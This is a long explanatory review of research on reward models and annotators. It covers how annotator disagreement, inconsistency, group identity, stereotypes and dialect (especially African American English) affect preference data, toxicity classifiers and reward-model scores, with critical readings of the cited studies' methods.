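Zhang and colleagues' solution is a reward model that predicts a range of opinions about each response, as a bell curve with a mean and a variance. To compare two responses, the method takes the difference between a value from each curve. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a strong one. Training brings the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and strong preferences as close as possible to the shares among the annotators.

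For example, suppose A's mean is one point higher than B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of annotators will prefer A, 16% will call it a tie and almost nobody will prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 60% for A, 17% for a tie and 23% for B. An ordinary reward model would base its prediction only on the one-point gap in both cases.

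The researchers tested how well each model picked the annotators' preferred response, and how well it recognised pairs of responses on which annotators strongly disagreed. They measured the second with AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair the annotators agreed on. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
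|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Bell curve, Siththaranjan and colleagues' version | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Bell curve, Zhang and colleagues' version | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new bell-curve model recognised disagreement better than the standard models without losing accuracy. The older version ignores ties and treats slight and strong preferences alike, which may be why it did worse. But even with the best result, 0.648, the model gets more than a third of such comparisons wrong. A wide curve also doesn't show which people disagree, so a developer who wants to serve particular groups needs other methods, such as a separate reward for each group.

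Replacing human annotators with a language model does not avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to judge the MultiPref pairs. It named a winner in 74% of the pairs where annotators diverged, about as often as in those where they agreed (73%). When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a risky request and one that refused, the model chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A dataset labeled by such a judge would reflect the model's tendency to favor compliance but would not show that people disagreed.

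### When annotators disagree with themselves

A 66% win rate can also come from people who have no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) looked for cases in PRISM where one person had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such comparisons, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because participants rated several responses side by side and a greeting can look better or worse depending on the alternatives.

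The researchers also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. More consistent annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

This kind of quality control would therefore also make the dataset's standard stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that unstable judgements tend to be lenient. The scale may explain part of this pattern, though, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Annotators' demographics and ideology explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so filtering by consistency would not simply remove one demographic or political group.

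Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that one person's choices might also change because annotators who spend long periods reading distressing material come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. If this raised the probability of picking the comforting response from 50% to 65% in 20% of choices, that response's overall win rate would rise from 50% to 53%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained model would become about 3.3 times as likely to write it as the alternative. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

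These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested the hypothesis. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot responses. A direct test would need records of what each annotator read before each choice, which only AI companies and their contractors are likely to have.

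## Does a model trained on one group's ratings adopt that group's standard?

Models trained on different groups' ratings behave differently, but the measured differences are small. The main experiments did not test each model against the group that supplied its ratings, so it is unclear how far a model adopts that group's standard. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with groups that differ in religiosity.

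### Language models tuned on different groups

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. In it, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot responses on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality, across 1,761 responses.

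All the prompts concerned gender. One was "Why are Australian women so aggressive and stupid?" The responses came from a language model without safety filtering. For some of them, the researchers told the model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

Toxicity ratings differed significantly by gender, but not by politics or ethnicity. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times women's, so if 30% of women call a response toxic, about 26% of men do. The paper's summary describes this as men rating responses "18% less toxic", but the 18% is a difference in odds.

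Conservatives and liberals may still have disagreed about particular responses in ways that cancelled out. Conservatives did give higher ratings than liberals for emotional awareness, which means recognising and considering the user's feelings. Black participants also gave higher ratings for it than white participants.

The researchers then used DPO to tune seven language models on ratings from one group at a time. In each comparison, both groups contributed the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the tuned models' responses from 0 to 1 for toxicity and marked whether each response showed emotional awareness.

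| Groups and quality | Odds ratio in the ratings | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Men against women, toxicity | 0.82 | Women's model 3.4 points less toxic |
| Conservatives against liberals, emotional awareness | 1.27 | Liberals' model 5.0 points more aware |
| Black against white participants, emotional awareness | 1.44 | White participants' model 4.7 points more aware |

These differences are in percentage points. For emotional awareness, a difference of five points means GPT-4o-mini classified five more responses in every 100 as emotionally aware. For toxicity, 3.4 points is a difference of 0.034 in the average score. Tuning on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered that score by 0.242, about seven times as much.

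### Did the models learn the groups' standards?

In all three comparisons, the model tuned on the more critical group's ratings scored better. Demanding annotators may teach a model to do better. But the scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini's own standard. The model tuned on Black participants' ratings may have learned to write what they consider emotionally aware, and GPT-4o-mini may not have rated it that way.

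Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement. That agreement makes GPT-4o-mini a reasonable judge of toxicity in general, but does not show which group's standard it shares. A better test would ask new people from each group to rate both models' responses without knowing which model wrote them. If each group preferred the model tuned on its own members' ratings, the models would have learned something specific to the groups.

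It is also unclear how a difference in strictness could have affected the models. Ali and colleagues treated the better-rated response in each pair as the chosen one, so uniformly stricter ratings would not change which response was chosen. The model trained on women's ratings would be less toxic only if women ranked some responses differently, or if the two sets of ratings covered different responses.

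The second possibility is real because each person rated only five responses, drawn at random. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, which cover at most 39% of the responses. An equally large random set of ratings from white participants would mostly cover other responses. Ali and colleagues equalised the number of ratings but do not report matching the responses.

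The differences were statistically significant when the researchers pooled the seven models. But all seven learned from the same ratings, so the test mainly measures whether the effect is consistent across models rather than how much it depends on who took part. Tuning models on two random halves of the participants would show how large a gap can arise by chance.

Members of each group also disagreed with one another about toxicity, so no group had a single standard for a model to adopt. Agreement within groups, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

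The experiment also did not test whether conservatives' toxicity ratings produce a different model from liberals', because the researchers tuned the political and ethnic groups' models only on emotional awareness. They did not ask about religion. They used DPO, which does not train a separate reward model, so there were no reward model scores to compare between groups.

### Is keeping every rating better than a majority vote?

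Ali and colleagues also varied how they combined ratings from people who disagreed. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 against 0.158). They conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The table also shows how many ratings or labels were available to each method, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Method | Ratings or labels available | Change in toxicity score |
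|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one annotator's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | About 260 | −0.039 |

The researchers did not control for the amount of training data. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many labels as majority voting did. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves one label per response, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the extra data cannot explain most of the advantage over majority voting.

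But averaging also hides disagreement. One "agree" and one "disagree" average to "neutral", the same result as two "neutral" answers. The success of averaging suggests that a better summary of conflicting answers was enough to train the models, without the individual answers.

Majority voting is a poor summary here because each response had only about three annotators and the scale had five points. If three people answer "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", there is no majority. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, which amounts to using one person's rating. That probably explains why majority voting did hardly better than using one annotator. With many annotators and a yes-or-no question, majority voting might lose much less information.

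The result for unanimous responses is even harder to interpret. Annotators disagreed about 85% of responses, so this method discarded most of the data. A fair test would train every method on the same number of examples.

Despite these problems, the comparison helps gauge the size of the group differences. Toxicity differed by 0.084 between majority voting and keeping every rating, more than twice the difference between the women's and men's models.

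### Rating scales and training methods

Finer rating scales also helped. Tuning on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, which is 8% more than with three-point ratings (0.225) and 22% more than with yes-or-no ratings (0.198). But the yes-or-no version also had fewer examples, because the researchers dropped every "neutral" answer to make it. The three-point version kept them all.

Of the technical choices Ali and colleagues tested, the training method made the largest difference. They compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. When they trained for both low toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO lowered it by 0.020. DPO raised emotional awareness by 0.084 and GRPO raised it by 0.029.

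GRPO needs a reward for each newly written response, which no annotator has rated. The paper gives a formula that converts human ratings into rewards, but it does not describe a reward model that predicts ratings for new text. GRPO might have done better with a well-trained reward model, so this comparison does not show that annotators' ratings have no effect in reinforcement learning.

Tuning on toxicity alone reduced toxicity more than tuning on both toxicity and emotional awareness. Tuning on emotional awareness alone also reduced toxicity, by about 0.15. Much of what the models learned therefore seems to be a general preference for better responses, which most groups probably share.

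### Classifiers trained on three annotator pools

Toxicity classifiers allow a cleaner comparison, because different groups can label the same comments. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) recruited three pools of American annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people in neither group. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments were selected for mentioning African Americans and another third for mentioning LGBTQ people.

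On average, the pools hardly differed. The control pool's odds of rating a comment as more toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. The gap was wider for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.820 times the LGBTQ pool's and 0.714 times the African American pool's. Disagreements on individual comments went in both directions, so they partly offset each other in the overall averages. For about one comment in eight, the control pool's average rating differed from each of the other pools' averages by at least one point on a four-point scale.

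These small average gaps may understate how much such groups differ in general, because annotators had to be between 18 and 35 and score at least 75% on screening questions with predetermined answers. The screening avoided ambiguous examples about the two groups, but it probably still excluded people with unusual standards.

Goyal and colleagues then trained a classifier on soft labels from each pool. They used AUC (also called AUROC) to measure how well each classifier ranked toxic texts above harmless ones.

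| Test set | Control | LGBTQ | African American | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| HateCheck, a hate speech test | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 | 0.664 |
| Civil Comments, real news comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 | 0.974 |

The classifier trained on LGBTQ annotators' ratings was the best of the three on the first two tests and the worst on the third. On HateCheck, all three beat Perspective, even though Perspective had far more training data. AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks texts, so these differences cannot come from one pool being uniformly stricter. But Goyal and colleagues report only one score per classifier on each test, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance in training.

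People outside the training pools labelled the test sets, so a high AUC means that a classifier agrees with those people, not with the pool that trained it. To test whether the classifiers adopted their pools' standards, researchers could hold out some of the 25,500 comments from training and compare every classifier with every pool's ratings. If they did, each classifier should agree best with its own pool. The individual ratings are public, so this would need no new annotation.

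The control classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.520 to a comment that supported LGBT rights and rejected the idea that gay marriage is a sin, while the LGBTQ classifier gave it 0.115. A comment mocking the length of the abbreviation "LGBTQ" scored 0.337 with the control classifier and 0.656 with the LGBTQ classifier. Both differences are in the direction one would expect from LGBTQ annotators, but they are only hints, because Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the comments where the classifiers disagreed most.

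They also tested whether classifiers label harmless sentences as toxic just because they mention a group. The LGBTQ classifier did better than the control classifier on harmless sentences containing "queer", "homosexual" or "Muslim", and slightly better on "gay". The African American classifier did better than the control on "Muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". Training on ratings from one minority therefore does not necessarily make a classifier fairer to another.

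*ModelCitizens* comes closer to testing a model against the group whose labels it was trained on. It tuned language models on toxicity labels from members of the group that each post targeted, including Muslims and Jews, and tested them on other posts labelled by members. One of the tuned models beat OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5%. But o4-mini had not been trained on this dataset, so the gain could come from training on similar posts, from learning members' standards, or from both. Comparing the tuned model with one trained on non-members' labels of the same posts would separate these two effects.

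### Do annotators' stereotypes reach the classifier?

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) tried to trace a belief, rather than an identity, from annotators to a trained model. Only the first of their three studies measured annotators' own stereotypes.

In that study, 857 American adults rated eight groups, including Muslims, Jews, immigrants and women, on warmth and competence. They then labelled 56 social media posts about these groups as hate speech or not. Participants labelled 3% more posts about a group as hate speech for each additional point of competence they saw in it on an eight-point scale, or about 23% more over the whole scale. Their views of a group's warmth made no significant difference.

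The second study used 27,665 posts labelled by 18 trained research assistants. Nobody had asked these annotators about their stereotypes, so the researchers estimated stereotypes from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on which words occur together in Wikipedia. A group counted as stereotypically competent if its name was close to words for qualities such as ability. The annotators disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low competence or warmth scores.

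For the third study, Davani and colleagues trained a classifier 100 times on random samples of these posts and counted its errors on the rest. It missed more hate speech and flagged more harmless posts when the posts mentioned a group with low scores. A one-point rise in a group's competence score was associated with about 20% fewer false alarms and 10% fewer misses.

The third study doesn't show that the classifier learned the stereotypes from the annotators, although the paper's title suggests that it learned them. The researchers counted an error whenever the classifier's label differed from the annotators' majority label, so a classifier that perfectly copied biased majority labels would have made no errors.

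The pattern has other possible explanations. Annotators disagreed more about posts on these groups, and inconsistent labels are harder to learn from, which would increase both kinds of error. The classifier also started from a language model trained on large amounts of ordinary text, so it could have absorbed the stereotypes before seeing any labels. To test the annotators' influence, researchers would need to train separate classifiers on labels from people with different measured stereotypes and compare them on the same posts.

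### Reward models for countries and minorities

Some researchers have trained reward models on the choices of particular groups, although not groups defined by religiosity. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues further trained an existing general reward model on the choices of PRISM participants, producing a separate version for each of seven countries. They tested each version on other participants from the same country.

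On average, the share of choices predicted correctly rose from 58.6% to 62.1%. The gain was largest for Mexico, from 51.6% to 60.9%, while accuracy for South Africa fell from 64.1% to 61.8%. These figures alone do not show that the models learned national standards, because the models may have learned what PRISM participants everywhere like. Researchers could test this by, for example, using the Mexican model to predict Chilean choices.

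The models also kept much of their original standard. The country versions were right on only 27% of the choices that contradicted the general reward model. When Oh and colleagues trained only on such choices, accuracy on them rose to 63%, but accuracy on all of a country's choices fell to 47%, worse than guessing. Training only on the choices that set a group apart can therefore produce a model that represents the group badly.

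A reward model trained on everyone's preferences follows the majority when those preferences conflict strongly. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 79% of majority choices but only 31% of minority choices, so it usually predicted the opposite of what the minority wanted. On another benchmark, it predicted 88% and 57%. But the researchers defined these groups by their preferences, which guaranteed that the groups would disagree. The preferences of groups defined by religion or politics would overlap much more.

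### The missing experiment on religiosity

No published experiment appears to have divided preference data by annotators' religiosity and trained a reward model on each part. Audits of finished reward models can show which opinions a model favours, but not which annotators' ratings led it to favour them. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests whether reward models can follow a description of a user's values, such as "God is not important in my life", so it cannot identify those annotators either.

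Existing data would support only parts of the experiment:

- PRISM contains preferences between chatbot responses, but it records religion, not religiosity. *Drift* (2025) also points out that each participant contributed at most 50 examples, too few to train a reliable reward model for one person. Researchers would have to pool people with the same religion.
- The survey by Kumar and colleagues records the importance of religion, but its participants rated single comments and did not choose between responses.
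- A dataset described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) has 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit, labelled by three Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom and three other people. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed, the Muslim annotators saw hate speech and the others did not. With so few people, nobody can separate the effect of religion from that of being an immigrant, or from individual habits.

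A convincing experiment would ask annotators which religion they belong to, how important it is to them, and what their politics, age and other traits are, since these might also explain a difference in their judgments. Very religious and non-religious annotators would then judge the same preference pairs. The pairs should include cases where a stricter standard could change the choice, such as a joke about religion paired with a blander joke.

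The researchers would train one reward model on each group's choices, starting from the same language model and using the same number of pairs. They would repeat the training several times and train other models on the choices of randomly divided groups of annotators, to see how large a difference arises by chance. They would then test both models on new pairs judged by new people from both groups. If religiosity matters, each model should predict its own group's choices better than the other model does.

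The measured gap between the two groups' reward models would depend heavily on the choice of test pairs. Suppose the groups lean in opposite directions on 10% of pairs, with 57% of religious annotators and 43% of non-religious ones choosing the same response, and each model learns its group's preferences perfectly. On those pairs, a group's own model would predict that group's choices correctly 57% of the time and the other group's model 43%, a gap of 14 points. Averaged over all pairs, the gap would be only 1.4 points.

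To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 400 independent judgements if they tested only the contested pairs, but about 4,000 if they tested all pairs. Both numbers would be higher for real reward models, because the models learn imperfectly and each annotator judges many pairs. The researchers would also have to choose the contested pairs in advance, using a separate sample of annotators, or they could mistake chance differences for real ones.

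To find out how much a difference between the reward models would change a chatbot's behaviour, the researchers would need to tune a language model with each reward model and ask both groups to rate the responses.

Researchers could start more cheaply with existing data. They could train one toxicity classifier on ratings from the very religious participants in Kumar and colleagues' study and another on ratings from the non-religious participants, then test both on ratings from participants left out of training. Comparing the classifiers would show whether they reproduce the difference between the groups' ratings, but not whether that difference affects choices between chatbot responses.

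## Whose opinions and dialects do reward models favour?

Audits of finished reward models have found that the models' scores match some groups' opinions better than others', and often favour mainstream English over African American English (AAE). A reward model can also avoid stereotypes about race and religion while preferring stereotypes about gender. Audits can seldom show whether annotators caused these patterns. The clearest evidence so far about causes concerns the language model from which developers build a reward model.

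### Turning rewards into opinions

Yang compared seven public reward models with people's answers to opinion surveys. One source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from American surveys by the Pew Research Center, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Yang gave each reward model a question with one of its possible answers, recorded the score, and repeated this for every answer. A formula called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 100%:

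share of answer c = exp(score of c) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all answers

With only two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Yang then compared the model's shares with the shares of a group's members who chose each answer:

alignment = 1 − (distance between the two sets of shares ÷ largest possible distance)

The final figure is the average over all questions. An alignment of 1 means the shares are identical, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible. For answers with an order, such as "very good" to "very bad", Yang used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. For answers without an order, Yang used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far each set of shares is from the average of the two.

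The next table gives an invented example with four ordered answers. In the group, 40% of people choose the first answer, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth.

| Reward model's scores | Resulting shares | Alignment with the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | 61%, 22%, 8%, 8% | 0.88 |
| 4, 2, 0, 0 | 85%, 12%, 2%, 2% | 0.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25% each | 0.83 |

The second model ranks the answers in the same order as the first, but its scores are twice as large, which lowers its alignment. The third model favours no answer over another, and its alignment is still 0.83.

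This makes Yang's overall figures hard to interpret. On PRISM's chatbot conversations, reward models' alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for a model from the OpenAssistant project. The choice of reward model affected alignment more than the demographic group did. But reward models use very different scales, so part of this range may come from the size of their scores rather than their opinions.

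### Which groups rank highest?

Comparing groups within one reward model avoids some of this problem, because the scale is the same for every group. Yang ranked the groups in OpinionQA by their alignment with each model and found that the seven rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and 0.67 for religions, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. On PRISM, the rankings were less similar, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.66 for individual traits.

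The models' answers best matched those of people from the American South with less formal education. People with family incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, as did those who chose "other" as their political party. Some religious groups ranked lower, and so did people with more extreme political views.

These rankings may partly reflect how much the members of each group agree with each other. A model that gave every answer the same score would have an alignment of 0.95 with a group that split 30/25/25/20 over the four answers in the example, but only 0.59 with a group that split 80/15/4/1. If several reward models give nearly equal scores to the answers to survey questions, they will all seem closest to divided groups and furthest from united ones, whatever those groups believe. That would fit the low rank of people with extreme political views. Ranking the groups by their alignment with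 a model that scores every answer equally would show how much of the pattern arises this way.

OpinionQA also records how often people attend religious services, from "never" to "more than once a week". Attendance is a closer measure of religiosity than affiliation, although a person can attend rarely and still consider religion very important. The seven models agree only loosely on whether frequent or infrequent attenders are better represented, with an average correlation of 0.44 between their rankings. The comparison also does not control for politics, age or region, so a religious group's low rank may not be due to religion.

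### Can a prompt change whose opinions the model favours?

If a reward model matches a group badly, a developer might try to correct it by describing the group in the prompt. Yang tested three kinds of description: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the trait with its answer filled in. For religion, Yang instructed the model to answer as if its present religion were, for example, Hinduism.

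None of the three descriptions reliably improved the match with the intended group, and most models did better without any description. The effect sizes were small, between 0.06 and 0.15. Descriptions also made two models more likely to give stereotyped text the higher score, but made one model less likely to.

Yang's models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow such descriptions better. Yang's models may have failed because reward models learn to score responses to ordinary requests, and their training data probably contains few examples in which the right answer depends on a stated religion or income.

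### Stereotypes that cancel out

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), a larger audit of stereotypes, shows how an average can hide bias. It tested 27 models and examined five of them closely. The main test uses StereoSet, a dataset of short contexts with alternative continuations. After "My professor is a Hispanic man", for example, the stereotypical continuation is "He came here illegally" and the anti-stereotypical one is "He is a legal citizen". The continuation that the reward model scores higher counts as its preference.

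The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the anti-stereotypical continuation won, calculated from the paper's log-odds. Skywork-8B is the most downloaded reward model in the audit.

| Stereotypes about | Pairs | Skywork-8B | Range for the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% | 33% to 48% |
| Professions | 827 | 42% | 39% to 52% |
| Race | 976 | 57% | 50% to 67% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% | 54% to 67% |
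| All four | 2,123 | 49% | 45% to 59% |

Skywork-8B favours stereotypes about gender and professions but disfavours those about race and religion. These preferences offset each other, so the model seems almost perfectly neutral overall.

The pattern for gender and professions also holds for most of the 16 dedicated reward models in the audit. Twelve significantly preferred gender stereotypes, 12 preferred occupational ones, and none significantly preferred the opposite in either category. On race, seven models preferred the stereotype and seven the anti-stereotype. The seven that preferred the anti-stereotype also scored highest on RewardBench, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better of two responses.

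The result for religion is much less certain. With only 78 pairs, the preference was statistically clear for just one of the five models. All five showed a preference in the same direction, but they are not independent. Three start from Llama 3 models, and two of those were trained on closely related preference data. Yang lists the religious terms in StereoSet as "Muslim", "Bible" and "Brahmin", which cover little of the world's religious life. The test also concerns how a model describes religious people, not whether its judgements match theirs, so a reward model could give low scores to every stereotype about Muslims and still differ from most Muslims on which jokes are offensive.

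A reward model that avoids stereotypes can still judge context poorly. StereoSet also includes irrelevant continuations, such as "The knee was bruised" after the sentence about the professor. Four of the five models scored the stereotypical continuation above the irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs, as a model that uses context should. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most strongly, scored the irrelevant continuation higher in 56% of pairs.

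InternLM2-7B was the least stereotyping of the five models, but this result depended on the wording of the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text with one more sentence, it preferred the anti-stereotype in 45% of pairs, down from 59%.

Different tests of the same bias can also give different results. ArmoRM-8B had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet. But on WinoGender, which changes only the pronoun in sentences about people at work, it chose "she" over "he" about half the time. A model can treat the two pronouns equally on average and still prefer a stereotypical description of a woman.

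### African American English in toxicity classifiers

Researchers found a bias against African American English (AAE) in toxicity classifiers before they looked for one in reward models. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) illustrated the bias with Perspective API's toxicity scores for two sentences with much the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, although AAE speakers would not consider the second sentence toxic.

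The researchers studied two widely used datasets, with about 25,000 and 100,000 labelled tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model trained on geotagged tweets and census data to identify words typical of AAE. The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the label "offensive" in one dataset (0.42) and with "abusive" in the other (0.35).

They then trained a classifier on each dataset and checked how often it wrongly flagged tweets that annotators had not considered toxic.

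| Label wrongly given | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (first dataset) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (second dataset) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The annotators had called these tweets harmless, so the errors were not just copied from their labels. The classifiers had learned that certain words usually come with a toxic label, and applied this too broadly. The bias also appeared when the researchers ran the first classifier on new data, a set of tweets by people who had reported their own race. It labelled 20.0% of tweets by African American authors and 13.5% of those by white authors as offensive.

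The correlations in the original labels have more than one possible cause. Some words that the dialect model treats as typical of AAE are swear words or slurs, so annotators may have reacted to those words rather than to the dialect. The tweets in the first dataset also came from a search for terms on a hate speech list, so its AAE tweets are not typical of AAE on Twitter.

### What happens when annotators know the dialect?

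Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids this problem by showing the same tweets to different annotators. They collected five judgements of each of 1,351 tweets under each of three conditions. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third group was asked directly to consider the author's likely race. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

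| Condition | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| With dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| With likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Annotators who were told the dialect or the author's likely race were significantly less likely to say that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. Only the information about race made a significant difference to whether they found the tweet offensive themselves. The tweets were the same with or without this information, so their wording, including the number of swear words, can't explain the drop.

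Sap and colleagues acknowledge that workers who are asked to think about an author's race may guess what the researchers hope to find, or may not want to seem prejudiced. This could explain some of the change in labels. The experiment shows that context can change the labels of AAE tweets by about ten percentage points, but it doesn't show which labels are more accurate. Because three-quarters of the workers were white, there is also little evidence of how AAE speakers would judge the tweets.

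Annotators' politics may also affect how they rate AAE, as the 2021 study of attitudes suggested, but some problems with AAE don't come from toxicity labels. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) notes that widely used language identification tools are more likely to misclassify AAE as non-English, an error that is unlikely to have come from annotators' views about offensive speech.

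### Responses in African American English

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models for a similar bias. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, each with one response marked as better, and removed those that involved programming, which left 1,843 pairs. They translated the prompts and responses into AAE with two sets of rules. One set changes grammar, turning "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?", for example. The other changes spelling to reflect pronunciation.

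A reward model that processes both dialects equally well should pick the better response equally often in each. All 17 models did worse in African American English, by one to seven points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%.

Some of the new errors concerned safety. In the PIN example, one model preferred a refusal when the exchange was in mainstream English, but preferred the response that gave a PIN when the exchange was in AAE. The test assumes that the better response stays better after translation, which seems reasonable for such cases.

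Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer responses in the same dialect as the prompt. All 17 models gave higher scores to responses in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in AAE. The effect sizes (the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences) were between 0.34 and 0.85 for AAE prompts, and between 0.39 and 0.96 for mainstream ones. The dialect of the prompt made little difference, so the models seem to favour mainstream responses in general.

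Whether this is harmful depends partly on what AAE speakers want from a chatbot. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers considered a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A preference for mainstream responses could therefore match what these speakers want, but a drop in accuracy is harder to defend because it gives people who write in AAE worse answers.

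The evidence is less consistent for human-written text. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 AAE texts, mostly tweets, and their mainstream versions written by humans. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. Because these texts were not responses to prompts, the researchers had to score them with an empty prompt, which reward models do not normally receive.

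The translation rules may also account for part of the difference. AAE speakers who checked the spelling rules rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. One translated response contains "uploat" instead of "upload". A reward model that penalises spelling mistakes would give such a response a low score even if it had no specific bias against AAE. Researchers could separate the effects of misspelling and dialect by adding an equal number of random misspellings to the mainstream responses and comparing the scores.

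### Questions in African American English

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten more recent reward models on 1,200 reasoning problems that exist in both AAE and standard American English, and found no consistent bias toward either dialect. Elle, who now publishes under a first name only, also wrote *Reward Model Perspectives*. Each model scored the same correct answer after each version of the question. The table shows the average difference, with positive numbers meaning a higher score after the standard version.

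| Type of problem | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All of these effects are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Five models gave significantly higher scores after standard questions, three gave higher scores after AAE questions, and two showed no significant difference.

Elle then scored individual word fragments as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?". Fragments found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 points higher on average than those found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This suggests that reward models do not simply penalise individual dialect words. But it is weak evidence of a preference for AAE, because the two sets of fragments also differ in meaning and formality,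 and "Calculate" is a strange answer in any dialect.

### Why the two dialect audits can both be right

*Rejected Dialects* found a consistent preference for mainstream English, while *The Dialect Tax* found that the preference changes direction. The results probably differ mainly because the two papers measured different things.

| | Mire and colleagues | Elle |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The response's dialect, or that of the whole exchange | The question's dialect |
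| What stays the same | The meaning | The meaning of the question, and the exact answer |
| Texts | Chat and safety prompts, plus tweets | Reasoning problems |
| Reward models | 17, mostly older | 10, mostly newer |

A reward model that scored mainstream responses higher regardless of how the user writes would show a strong bias in the first audit and almost none in the second.

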